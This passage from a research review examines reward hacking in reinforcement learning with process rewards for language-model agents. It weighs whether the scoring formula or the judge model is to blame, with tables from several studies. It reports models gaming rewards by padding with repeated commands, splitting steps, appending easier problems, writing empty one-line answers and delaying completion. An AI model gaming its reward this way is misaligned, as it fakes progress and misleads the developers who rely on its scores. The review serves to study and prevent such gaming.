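The most informative experiment trained Qwen-3.5-9B on software repair for 30 steps, once with the full reward and once without the penalties (γ). Without them, repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model, and the agent filled its attempts with fixed messages, placeholder commands and files it had already read. It made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties, which showed almost none of this behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent trained without penalties solved 49.4%, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with them and 44.0% for the untrained model.

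This is unusually direct evidence of gaming, because only the penalties changed between the two runs. The judge's stage conditions were specific and partly formal, yet the agent learned within 30 steps to satisfy them with empty activity. Simple automatic rules fixed most of the problem, but they catch only the habits the developers listed, so an agent that makes a trivial edit between two test runs would break none of them.

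Longer training produced these results:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B before training | 44.0% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| After training | 64.2% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B before training | 83.0% | 64.7% | 69.6% |
| After training | 84.2% | 68.2% | 77.3% |

These gains come from the whole method, including the practice that any reinforcement learning provides. In a shorter comparison on software repair, the 9B model trained on outcomes alone improved for 15 steps, then lost nearly all the gain by step 20, while the model trained with the full method kept improving. That outcome-only run may have been a weak baseline, because Pu and colleagues' agent gained more on the same benchmark from an outcome-based reward. Planning alone explains little of the gains, since removing it lowered the untrained model's score only from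 44.0% to 42.4%.

### Stage rewards where every attempt fails

*Lean4AgenticRL* uses stage rewards only when all attempts in a group fail or at least 75% succeed. In other groups, each step gets the outcome reward, because the final results already provide a good signal. But in a group where every attempt fails, an attempt can outscore the others only by passing the judge.

In these groups, the small weight on stage rewards offers no protection. Ordinary steps earn either −0.8 or −1.2, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, just as it canceled the size of the search reward in the earlier example.

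The penalties also become weaker. Suppose a failed group contains ten steps from one stage. Seven come from attempts that failed the stage and earn −1.2 each. The other three come from an attempt that passed it. Two are ordinary steps at −0.8, and one is a repeated command at −1.0. The mean is −1.1, so the repeated command is above average. Its advantage is 0.6, and training makes it more likely despite the penalty. This happens whenever steps from failed stages outnumber the unpenalized steps from passed ones, which is likely on a hard task. If the attempt fails the stage anyway, breaking a rule adds no further penalty.

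A wrong verdict from the judge can have a much larger effect. If 32 attempts all fail a stage and the judge mistakenly passes one, training reinforces the steps in that attempt as strongly as it would reinforce a single real success under an outcome reward, assuming all attempts have the same number of steps. The developers had another model review 5,912 stage verdicts from training, and it found 4.84% of them wrong. At that rate, a group of 32 would contain one or two errors per stage, though in some of these the judge would have failed a sound stage. The most common cause was that the judge read only part of a long attempt. The rate is an average over many tasks and could be higher on stages that the agent has learned to fake.

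The agent nevertheless showed almost no repetition after training with the penalties. This may be partly because a repeated command still does worse than an ordinary step in the same stage, which has an advantage of 1.9 in the example. The agent may also have learned to avoid repetition on tasks it usually solves, where the penalty is severe (a repeated command earns −1.0 instead of 1.5), and carried that habit over to harder tasks.

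Stage rewards may also track progress before the first success, though the evidence is a single example that the developers selected. On a terminal task about chess, the 27B model failed before training and at two later checkpoints, but it passed more stages each time (2 of 8, then 4 of 7, then 5 of 6), and it solved the task at the last checkpoint. No ablation restricts stage rewards to tasks the agent mostly solves, so the benefit of using them in failed groups is unmeasured. A safer version of the rule would give penalized steps in failed attempts a reward below −1.2, so that a repeated command could never rank above an honest failure.

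### Cost, drift and shared blind spots

DeepSeek complained that retraining a scorer takes too much computing power, and newer methods have reduced the extra computation but not eliminated it. PRIME adds 28% to each training step. ARCO calls its scorer at every action, so the extra computation grows with the length of the task. *Lean4AgenticRL* trained its 9B model on about 164,000 attempts, and its procedure uses language models to formalise the plan, sort the steps and judge the stages for each attempt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that maintaining a scorer after release also takes resources.

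A more fundamental objection is that retraining needs a trustworthy result to learn from. PRIME and ARCO correct their scorers with known answers, and a developer who has those can reward the final result directly. Retraining is then worthwhile only if it makes learning faster, as it did in PRIME. It also helps least on the hardest tasks. PRIME drops problems that the policy almost never solves, so its results don't show whether retraining helps when every attempt in a group fails.

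If the checker that judges final results is unreliable, retraining passes its errors on to the step scores. Suppose it accepts confident wrong answers. A scorer trained on its verdicts will begin to reward the steps that lead to such answers, and each new batch from the policy will contain more of those steps. The scorer and the policy will both move further from correct answers, while the scorer appears accurate because it agrees with the checker. Liu and colleagues also apply iStar to open-ended conversations, where a numerical rating decides which attempts count as good, so the scorer can be no more reliable than that rating.

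Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and Choudhury's PRMs did not. A judge built from the same model as the policy may accept the same false arguments. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in their survey that a language model's ability to judge solutions is closely related to its ability to solve the problems, especially in mathematics and programming. Judges are therefore likely to be weakest on the tasks that the policy can't yet do, where developers most want step rewards.

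Accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to show that a judge is good enough. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate PRMs by the policies they train. The length of the trial run also matters, because Choudhury's PRM would have passed such a test if it ended at step 400 and failed a longer one.

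## Whether the formula or the judge is at fault

Developers who replace the sum of step scores and developers who improve the judge disagree about what causes gaming. If the sum is the cause, a new formula should end the gaming even with the same judge. If the judge is the cause, gaming should return under any formula, because the agent can still find steps that the judge overrates.

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model exploited rewards built from a judge's verdicts, and both those who blame the formula and those who blame the judge can find support in it.

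### One judge, three exploits

The judge is a language model with 14 billion parameters that reads a mathematics problem and a solution, explains whether each step is correct, and ends with an overall verdict of yes or no. It did well on ProcessBench, the usual test of finding the first error in a solution, with an F1 score of 65.7, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues used. Rahman and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the judge's output, without known answers, and varied how they turned that output into a reward.

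One version rewarded the average step score along with the verdict:

R = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here the judge marks k of the n steps correct, and y is 1 for a "yes" verdict and 0 for a "no". The model learned to split simple operations into many steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with the same correct answer both times.

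Even a perfect judge would not prevent this. Suppose four attempts fail, each with exactly one wrong step, and the judge labels every step accurately.

| Steps in the attempt | Steps marked correct | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.36 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.39 | 1.0 |

The attempts contain the same mistake, but it lowers the average least in the longest one. GRPO then turns small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Splitting a solution into more steps doesn't raise the reward when every step is right, because the fraction of correct steps, k/n, is then 1 at any length, but few long solutions are free of mistakes. In the 39-step solution, the model lists 14 among the numbers greater than 16 and discards it two steps later. If the judge marked that mistake as wrong, averaging would lower the model's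 reward by only 0.01.

In a second version, the step reward was +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into one step. Suppose two solutions are both correct and the judge marks every step correct. One has a single step, which scores 1, and the other has four, which score 0.25 each. Training subtracts the average over all five steps (0.4) from each score and divides by their standard deviation (0.3), so the single step gets 2.0 and each of the four gets −0.5. Each step's value is then added to the values of the steps after it, so the first of the four ends up with −2.0. Training discourages the second solution, though it is correct, because it has four steps. Cheng and colleagues' model stopped writing blank lines for a similar reason.

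The third exploit appeared when the reward was only the judge's verdict, with no step scores. The model failed to solve the problem it was given, then added another that it could solve. In one case, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the right answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and received the full reward of 1. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three mathematics tests fell to nearly zero.

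No formula could have repaired that reward, because it consisted of a single number that was wrong. The fault isn't specific to step rewards, since a version of the judge that gave a verdict without checking steps also failed in this way, though only after about 400 training steps.

### What stopped each exploit

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with format rules, without changing the judge. A program gave zero to any response that did not contain exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, or that continued after the answer. With these rules in place, training on the judge's verdicts raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The judge was evidently good enough at assessing well-formed solutions, though its verdicts on malformed ones were useless.

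The format rules did not stop the splitting. That version of the reward remained the worst of the four tested, and the simplest fix was to drop the average and reward only the verdict. For the collapse into a single step, the paper mentions "step penalties" but never defines them, so other developers can't easily reuse them.

The judge also contributed to the first two exploits. When the model wrote everything as one step, the judge typically marked the first part of it correct, which was enough for a positive advantage. Splitting can come from the formula in one run and mainly from the judge in another. It also appeared under a reward called Selective Advantage, which has no term for the average. This reward gives every step the advantage of the whole attempt, but cancels it for correct steps in failed attempts and for wrong steps in successful ones. Solutions still kept getting longer,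 which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the judge struggling with long solutions and marking few of their steps as wrong.

### The same labels under different formulas

A cleaner test of the formula keeps the step labels fixed. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled +1 or −1, and a right answer adds 1 to the total. For every question, the paper checks which attempt had the highest total.

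If the formula simply adds up the step rewards, a wrong attempt with eleven good lines and one bad one earns 10, while a right answer after five good lines earns 6. This can happen even when every label is correct. The table shows how the attempts divided under each formula.

| Formula | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
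|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Subtracting the attempt's average | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the plain sum, three in ten of the top-scoring attempts were wrong, and most right answers scored lower than another attempt at the same question. Delta, the formula from Gao and colleagues, nearly eliminated the second problem but still put many wrong attempts at the top. Delta's total depends only on the first line's label and whether the answer is right, so a right answer scores 2 or 0 and a wrong one scores 1 or −1. A wrong attempt can come first only if no attempt was right, or if every right one began with a line labelled as poor.

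The formula in the last row subtracts the attempt's average step reward from each step. If the labels are +1, +1 and −1, the average is ⅓ and the steps earn ⅔, ⅔ and −1⅓, which add up to zero. Only the final answer then affects the total, so the formula guarantees the perfect result. A second correction, which adjusts step rewards according to whether the answer was right, had the same result. Forbes and colleagues present the dataset as evidence that PRMs reward long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. But they changed only the formula, so the dataset is stronger evidence against summing the step rewards than against the judge. They trained no model, though, and a policy in training would not keep producing attempts like those in the dataset.

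### Changing the formula in actual training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to a controlled training experiment, although its models write medical advice and use no tools. It trained Qwen3-4B on checklists. A language model judged each item, and the reward was the weighted sum of the items. The score for covering the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but a second score, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever with almost 11,000 characters, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

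The researchers then kept the wording of every item but changed how the items counted toward the score. They grouped related items, and a group earned its weight only if the answer met every item in it. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted items and an answer misses only the advice to go to hospital. It scores 0.9 if the items are added up. If the missed item belongs to a group of five, the answer scores 0.5, and extra tips elsewhere can't make up for the loss.

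Grouping the items recovered a third of the lost quality, and asking the judge for one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, and a judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order. These results are strong evidence that the formula matters. But roughly 60% of the loss remained under the better formula, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. The full method also rewrote each group's description and added a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, far below the untrained model.

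Part of the remaining loss may come from the judge. Before training, a judge from the same family as the reward judge accepted answers that a second judge rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this rose to nearly half. The model apparently learned to write in a way that this family of judges overrates.

Two theoretical papers explain why a sum of scores can go wrong even when each score is accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can give the same number to very different kinds of behaviour, which GRPO then treats as equal. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a policy that can pursue either a main reward or an easier secondary one. In this model, if the formula treats the two alike, training reinforces the easier one faster and the policy then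 pursues it more often, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Judges that reward empty or impossible steps

The evidence against judges comes mainly from stress tests, in which researchers change a solution in a way that should either leave its score unchanged or lower it sharply. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. They padded the solutions with restatements, reordered independent steps, or added confident phrases such as "clearly", none of which was meant to alter the answer. The table gives the share of solutions whose score still rose by more than 10%.

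| PRM | Padded | Reordered | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its scores hardly tracked correctness to begin with (a correlation of 0.10, against 0.38 to 0.43 for the others).

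Gao and colleagues had already found that padding can raise an average if it scores above it. Shihab and colleagues give the exact change. If a solution has k steps with an average score of a, and someone adds m steps with an average score of b, the score changes by

m / (k + m) · (b − a)

If four steps average 0.8, adding four restatements scored at 0.9 raises the average by 0.05, and adding four scored at 0.7 lowers it by the same amount. Whether padding raises an average therefore depends only on the judge's scores, whereas either set of restatements would raise a sum. How much of the fault lies with the formula and how much with the judge depends on which formula is used, and people debating the question often overlook this.

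These tests did not let a model search for weaknesses, but *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) did. It first used GPT-4o to make controlled changes to problems and solutions. Changes of style had little effect on the scores from two PRMs, as should be the case, but the PRMs were much less reliable on content. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the score by an average of 0.78 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but only 0.15 with Skywork-PRM. Deleting the question lowered it by just 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork, so a model could easily exploit either PRM by answering a different question.

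Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in two runs on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a PRM's score as the reward, without adding up step scores. In the run with a small Skywork PRM, the reward was the score of the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. To see what the model had learned, they reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.25 before training to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from wording.

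With the Qwen PRM, the reward was the lowest step score, the formula that removes any gain from padding. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the PRM to penalize. Cheng and colleagues' model, also trained on a minimum-based reward, ended up writing thank-you notes.

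This is the best evidence that a new formula doesn't end gaming when the judge is the only source of reward. But the test is extreme, because the small model could solve almost none of the problems, so gaming was nearly the only way for it to earn more. The two runs also differ in both the judge and the formula, and the minimum itself encourages short, empty answers.

Correcting a judge can help even if the formula stays the same. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) studied PRMs that guide a search for the best solution, without training the policy. In one example, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers looked inside the PRM for features that were more active on wrong steps with high scores than on other steps. They then recomputed each score as an average over the values such a feature usually takes,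 so that its activity in a particular step no longer affected the score. Across three models and two PRMs, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge's errors were therefore causing some wrong answers, though not many. A search over a few candidates also selects for a judge's errors much less strongly than thousands of training updates do.

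### What this means for agents with tools

The formula is at fault in some cases and the judge in others. Summing or averaging step scores can reward useless steps even when every label is right, but a formula that adds nothing up can still reward a useless answer if the judge is faulty. Changing the formula is a good, easy remedy for splitting and padding, but the agent can still write whatever the judge overrates.

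Most of this evidence comes from written solutions. The few clear cases with agents are also split, with one pointing to the formula and the other to the judge. The chemistry agent's calls were compared exactly with a list, so no judge could be at fault, and replacing recall with F1 ended the excess calls. Choudhury's household agent became worse under a PRM even though the method never added up the scores, which suggests the PRM was at fault, and an ensemble of PRMs did not reveal the problem.

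Judging an agent's steps is also harder than checking algebra. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts with tools. A step gets +1 if it advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but adds little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. When 20 language models labelled the same steps, they leaned towards positive labels and often confused neutral steps with errors. A positive bias is the worst kind when step rewards are summed, because an agent can then raise its total by adding empty steps.

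The human labels suggest that a more accurate judge would help. In failed attempts at GAIA, agents took 7.8 steps on average, and people marked 27.1% of them as useful, or about 2.1 steps. Successful attempts averaged 4.0 steps, with 80.9% marked useful, or about 3.2. Counting useful steps would therefore rank the average success above the average failure, even though the failures are nearly twice as long. The same holds for the other three sets of tasks in the benchmark. But none of these agents was trying to maximise that count. An agent in training could still split one useful action into three smaller ones, each correctly scored +1.

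### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies the formula and the judge separately while training an agent that uses tools. Such an experiment would need two comparisons. In both, a program that the agent cannot access would check the final result of each task.

| Comparison | If the formula is at fault | If the judge is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen judge, several formulas | Gaming stops under some formulas, and real success holds up | Gaming changes its form but returns under every formula |
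| One formula, several judges | Splitting and padding continue even with the best judge | Gaming starts later or stops as the judge improves |

The first comparison could use the plain sum, the average, the minimum, Delta and a capped sum. Every run should start from the same model and include the same reward for the final result. The researchers would also have to match how strongly the step rewards influence training, because a weight of 0.2 has a different effect under a sum than under a minimum. Otherwise, a formula might look safe only because it makes the step scores too weak to matter.

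For the second comparison, the judges should range from a small PRM to one that can see a reference solution. Each judge's accuracy could be measured beforehand with the human labels from Fan and colleagues or with *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether a PRM can tell right from wrong actions at single points in a task. This comparison is worth running under the sum and at least one other formula, since Shihab and colleagues' result implies that, with the same judge, padding can raise the reward under one formula and lower it under another.

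In both comparisons, people would need to label new steps periodically during training, because the agent may learn to write steps unlike those used to test the judge. The runs would also need to continue well past 400 training steps, the point after which Choudhury's agent began to decline.

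## Whether step rewards are worth the risk on long tasks

Dropping step rewards would avoid faults in both the formula and the judge. But the agent would lose whatever it learns from them, and that loss should be largest on long tasks, where a single final score gives the least information about each step. Pu and colleagues argue that agents can learn such tasks from the outcome alone. However, PURE learned faster with step scores, and *Lean4AgenticRL* reports gains from them on software repair. To weigh the benefit of step rewards against the damage from gaming, a developer needs an experiment that measures both.

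### An agent that edits film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, ran such an experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on parts of a trailer editor's job, using 49 films and their released trailers. There were four types of task:

- *Content Selection*: pick the shots that belong in a stretch of trailer from 21 to 36 candidates.
- *Narrative Sequencing*: put shuffled shots in order.
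- *Rough Cut*: decide where each shot starts and ends.
- *Fine Cut*: choose dialogue, music and transitions for a finished sequence of pictures, and render the result as a video.

The agent had a command line, eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound, and a limit of 100 turns. Before training, it averaged 15 to 22 turns on the first three task types and 87 on Fine Cut. It trained on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the researchers tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from the other six films.

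Outcome scores run from 0 to 1. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program compares the agent's answer with the released trailer. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies about half of the Rough Cut score and all of the Fine Cut score. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn, giving +1 for relevant new information or a real advance in the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or pointless repetition. The step reward is the average of three of these judgments.

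Each turn's advantage is then

A = A_outcome + λ · (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where r is the turn's score, and the mean and standard deviation come from the same turn number in the other attempts at the task as well as this one. Zhao and colleagues compared three settings of the weight λ: zero, 0.5 throughout, and 0.5 at first but reduced to zero over updates 20 to 30. Each run lasted 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update.

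| Reward in training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome and steps, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome and steps, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

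(The 0.46 is calculated from the other scores in its row.) When the step reward was kept throughout training, the agent improved less than half as much as it did with the outcome reward alone. On Content Selection, it scored lower than before training and barely above the 0.478 it would have earned by selecting every shot. Removing the step reward partway through gave the best overall score.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving feedback on every token by training the agent to imitate a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy had the reference answers, the agent scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When the copy had suggestions for each turn, the agent scored 0.044. These results suggest that more frequent feedback is not better in itself.

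### More looking and fewer finished edits

The gaming is easy to see in how the agents worked. The figures are averages per attempt, except for the last column.

| Reward in training | Turns | Tool calls | Images seen | Attempts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and steps, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
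| Outcome and steps, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering an edit, and an attempt with no edit scores zero. After update 30 of training, its outcome reward fell while its step reward kept rising.

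The formula does not add up scores over an attempt, so an extra turn earns nothing by itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that looking and reasoning helped at first and that the agent then overdid them. The scoring rules may have contributed, because they reward new information but not routine file operations. Suppose four attempts are still running at turn 30. Three of them inspect another shot and score +1, while the fourth writes its answer to a file and scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each inspection gets 0.5 and the turn that finishes the job gets −1.5. With λ at 0.5, these become 0.25 and −0.75. The outcome reward discourages delay, since unfinished attempts score zero, but the agent still has a reason at every turn to put off finishing.

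Reducing the weight to zero removed most of this behaviour, but the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. The extra work may have been worthwhile on Narrative Sequencing, where the agent took 52.5 turns instead of 32.3 and scored higher. On Rough Cut it took 54.3 turns instead of 37.7 and scored slightly lower. The image model that Dong and colleagues trained also kept calling its tools after the reward for doing so had ended, so some of the unwanted effects of a step reward probably persist after it is removed.

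### Why the longest task gained most

On Fine Cut, the temporary step reward raised the score from 0.201 with the outcome reward alone to 0.293, a gain of about 45%. On the other three types, the difference was between −0.017 and +0.052. The fixed weight also helped on Fine Cut, despite the gaming.

Zhao and colleagues think the reason is that long attempts mix good and bad turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled every turn of the untrained agent as good, neutral or bad in one of the four rounds of testing. If an attempt has g good turns and b bad ones, its mixing score is

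2 · min(g, b) / (g + b)

The mixing score is 0 when the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad, and 1 when they are evenly split. An average Fine Cut attempt had 87 turns, of which about 15 were good, 31 were bad and the rest were neutral. Its mixing score is therefore 2 · 15 / 46 = 0.65, which matches the reported average. An outcome reward gives all 46 non-neutral turns the same credit. If the attempt does better than its group, training reinforces the 31 bad turns along with the 15 good ones.

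An average Content Selection attempt had 22 turns, about 12 good and 2 bad, and scored 0.29 for how mixed its turns were. Giving every turn in a successful attempt the same credit is therefore right far more often than wrong, so a step reward has little to correct. Narrative Sequencing and Rough Cut were not much more mixed, at 0.36 and 0.39.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four types of task that differ in more than length. The labels also come from the same model that supplied the step reward, and its judgment of what needed correcting may be wrong. A bigger concern is that Fine Cut is the only type that a language model scores entirely. The step judge and the outcome judge are separate models, but both are Gemini models and may favor the same kinds of edit. On the two types that a program scores, the temporary step reward lowered the score by 0.017 on one and raised it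 by 0.052 on the other. The gain on Fine Cut is large enough that a shared bias probably doesn't explain all of it, but having human editors compare the rendered videos would provide better evidence.

### Where the schedule came from

The weight stays at 0.5 up to update 20. From there to update 30, at update u, it is

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20) / 10)³

Cubing makes the weight on the step reward fall quickly at first, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25, so the step reward has nearly disappeared halfway through the interval.

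Zhao and colleagues chose this schedule after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong. They restarted from that run's saved model at update 20 and continued with a falling weight. Both versions share their first 20 updates, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. They based the schedule on curves from training attempts, not on results from the test films. But they tried only one schedule, and every result comes from one random seed. They also didn't go back and adjust the outcome-only run's settings in a comparable way.

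Choudhury's household agent began to decline only after 400 training steps, but the right time to remove the step reward presumably depends on the judge, the reward's weight and the model, so these timings are of little use to other developers. They can still copy the procedure, which is to train with the step reward, measure real success separately, and save the model often. When step reward rises while success falls, they can return to a model saved before the decline and remove the step reward. This wastes some training and requires a measure of success that the agent isn't also gaming.

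Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, avoid having to choose when to stop using step rewards. They train a copy of the agent on step rewards for a while, have it attempt some tasks, and replace the step rewards from those attempts with outcome rewards. The main agent learns only from outcome rewards, but an eighth of each batch comes from the copy, favoring its most successful attempts. If the copy pads its steps, the main agent can still pick up the padding from a successful attempt, but padding in a failed attempt earns no reward.

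With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this raised success over ordinary GRPO by 5.7% in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and by 5.5% in WebShop, the online shop. Liu and colleagues gave the main agent no more data per update than the baseline had, but training the copy appears to take extra computing power. An agent rewarded only for outcomes could use that power to make more attempts.

### Progress that a program can check

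The best replicated comparison is in *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and repeated each run three times. After every turn, a program reruns the tests that decide whether the task is complete. The turn earns 0.5 times the change in Φ, the share of tests passed.

Suppose the task is to move a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and switch off two others. A test, rather than a judge, checks each change. An agent that moves the alarm and switches off only one of the others fails the task, but it earns 0.17 for each of those two turns. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing. Switching an alarm back on loses what the agent gained by switching it off, so the agent can't gain by repeating the two. A successful attempt scores 1.5 in total, and a failed one always scores less than 0.5.

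The table gives the percentage of standard test tasks completed. One version adds the final progress to the attempt's total score, and the other also gives each turn credit for the progress still to come, so a turn that passes a test gets more credit than the turn after it.

| Model | GRPO, outcome only | Best outcome-only method | Progress in the total only | Progress credited by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
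| 4B | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Adding progress only to the total reward did not reliably help. Crediting progress turn by turn beat ordinary GRPO by 3.7 to 5.4 points at every model size, which is more than the usual variation between runs. But its lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models grew. On a harder test with unfamiliar apps, that lead was 3.9 points for the smallest model, 0.7 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest.

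Ma and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to larger models failing less often, which leaves less information for step rewards to recover. If they are right, the gain should return when a large model trains on tasks that are hard for it, but they did not test this.

Even reliable progress checks often can't distinguish one failed attempt from another. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed in progress in 54.9% of groups with the 4B model and 38.6% with the 9B model. In the remaining groups, all attempts made the same progress, so adding progress to the score could not rank one above another.

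A small discount on later rewards made a bigger difference than the step reward did. Ma and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, a common setting in older reinforcement learning, so a turn 40 turns before a success gets only 13% (0.95⁴⁰) of the credit. Compared with no discount, success fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three sizes. The agents made shorter attempts, and the drop was mostly on medium and hard tasks. A developer who compares sparse and dense rewards while using a discount may therefore be measuring the discount's effect.

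### Rewards for an almost finished job

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 longer tasks, such as cleaning six months of messy shop records and loading them into a database. A typical attempt by Gemini 3.6 Flash takes 12.4 minutes, about six times as long as in the slowest earlier training set they examined. A program creates each task by taking a complete, correct solution and damaging the files, so it can later check how much the agent has repaired. The agent earns 1 for passing and up to 0.25 for the progress in its final files. Before admitting a task, the researchers check that 14 scripted attempts at gaming it earn no progress reward.

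All eight attempts in one group scored zero under the outcome reward. Two agents had submitted an incomplete database, and five had run out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The last had built the whole database correctly but never submitted it. The outcome reward wastes a lot of information by treating that attempt like the other seven, while the progress reward ranks it first.

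Hu and colleagues trained a 27B model with this reward, and it then solved 65% more computing and mathematics tasks within five tries. An unknown part of that gain came from the new training tasks. Their reward adds progress only to the attempt's total, and that version did not reliably help on AppWorld. The two results may be compatible, because adding progress to the total matters most when every attempt in a group fails, which happens much more often on harder tasks.

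### Short tasks, small tests and partial credit

Researchers often cite three other comparisons in favour of denser rewards, but these are weaker evidence than they appear.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model on text adventure games that take about ten steps. With PPO, a reward only at the end raised the success rate from 29% to 41%, a reward about every three steps left it at 29%, and a reward at almost every step raised it to 58%. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, the success rate reached 35% with a reward only at the end and 55% with either of the more frequent rewards. They conclude that the frequency of rewards needs tuning to the algorithm. They may be right, but each figure comes from 100 test games and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so PPO's lack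 of improvement with a reward every three steps could easily be the result of one unlucky run.

Their programming result looks more dramatic. An 8B model went from 4% to only 4.2% when rewarded for passing all the tests, but to 22% when rewarded for the share of tests passed. When a language model wrote the tests instead, the best result was 9.3%, which is a good reason to prefer real tests to model-written ones.

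The comparison with the all-or-nothing reward is much less fair. Wang and Ammanabrolu use only 25 test tasks and measure the result by the share of tests passed, which is also what the second model was trained on. In training, they made only four attempts at each task. At a success rate of 4%, only about 15% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure, compared with 73% of groups of 32, so the all-or-nothing reward had very little chance to work.

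*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on a travel-planning task with 1,000 test questions. The rewards were credit for full success only, partial credit for each constraint a plan satisfies, such as the budget, and a schedule that starts with partial credit and ends with success only. The table gives the percentage of fully successful plans.

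| Model | Success only | Partial credit | Partial credit, then success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.8 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 46.6 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 60.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

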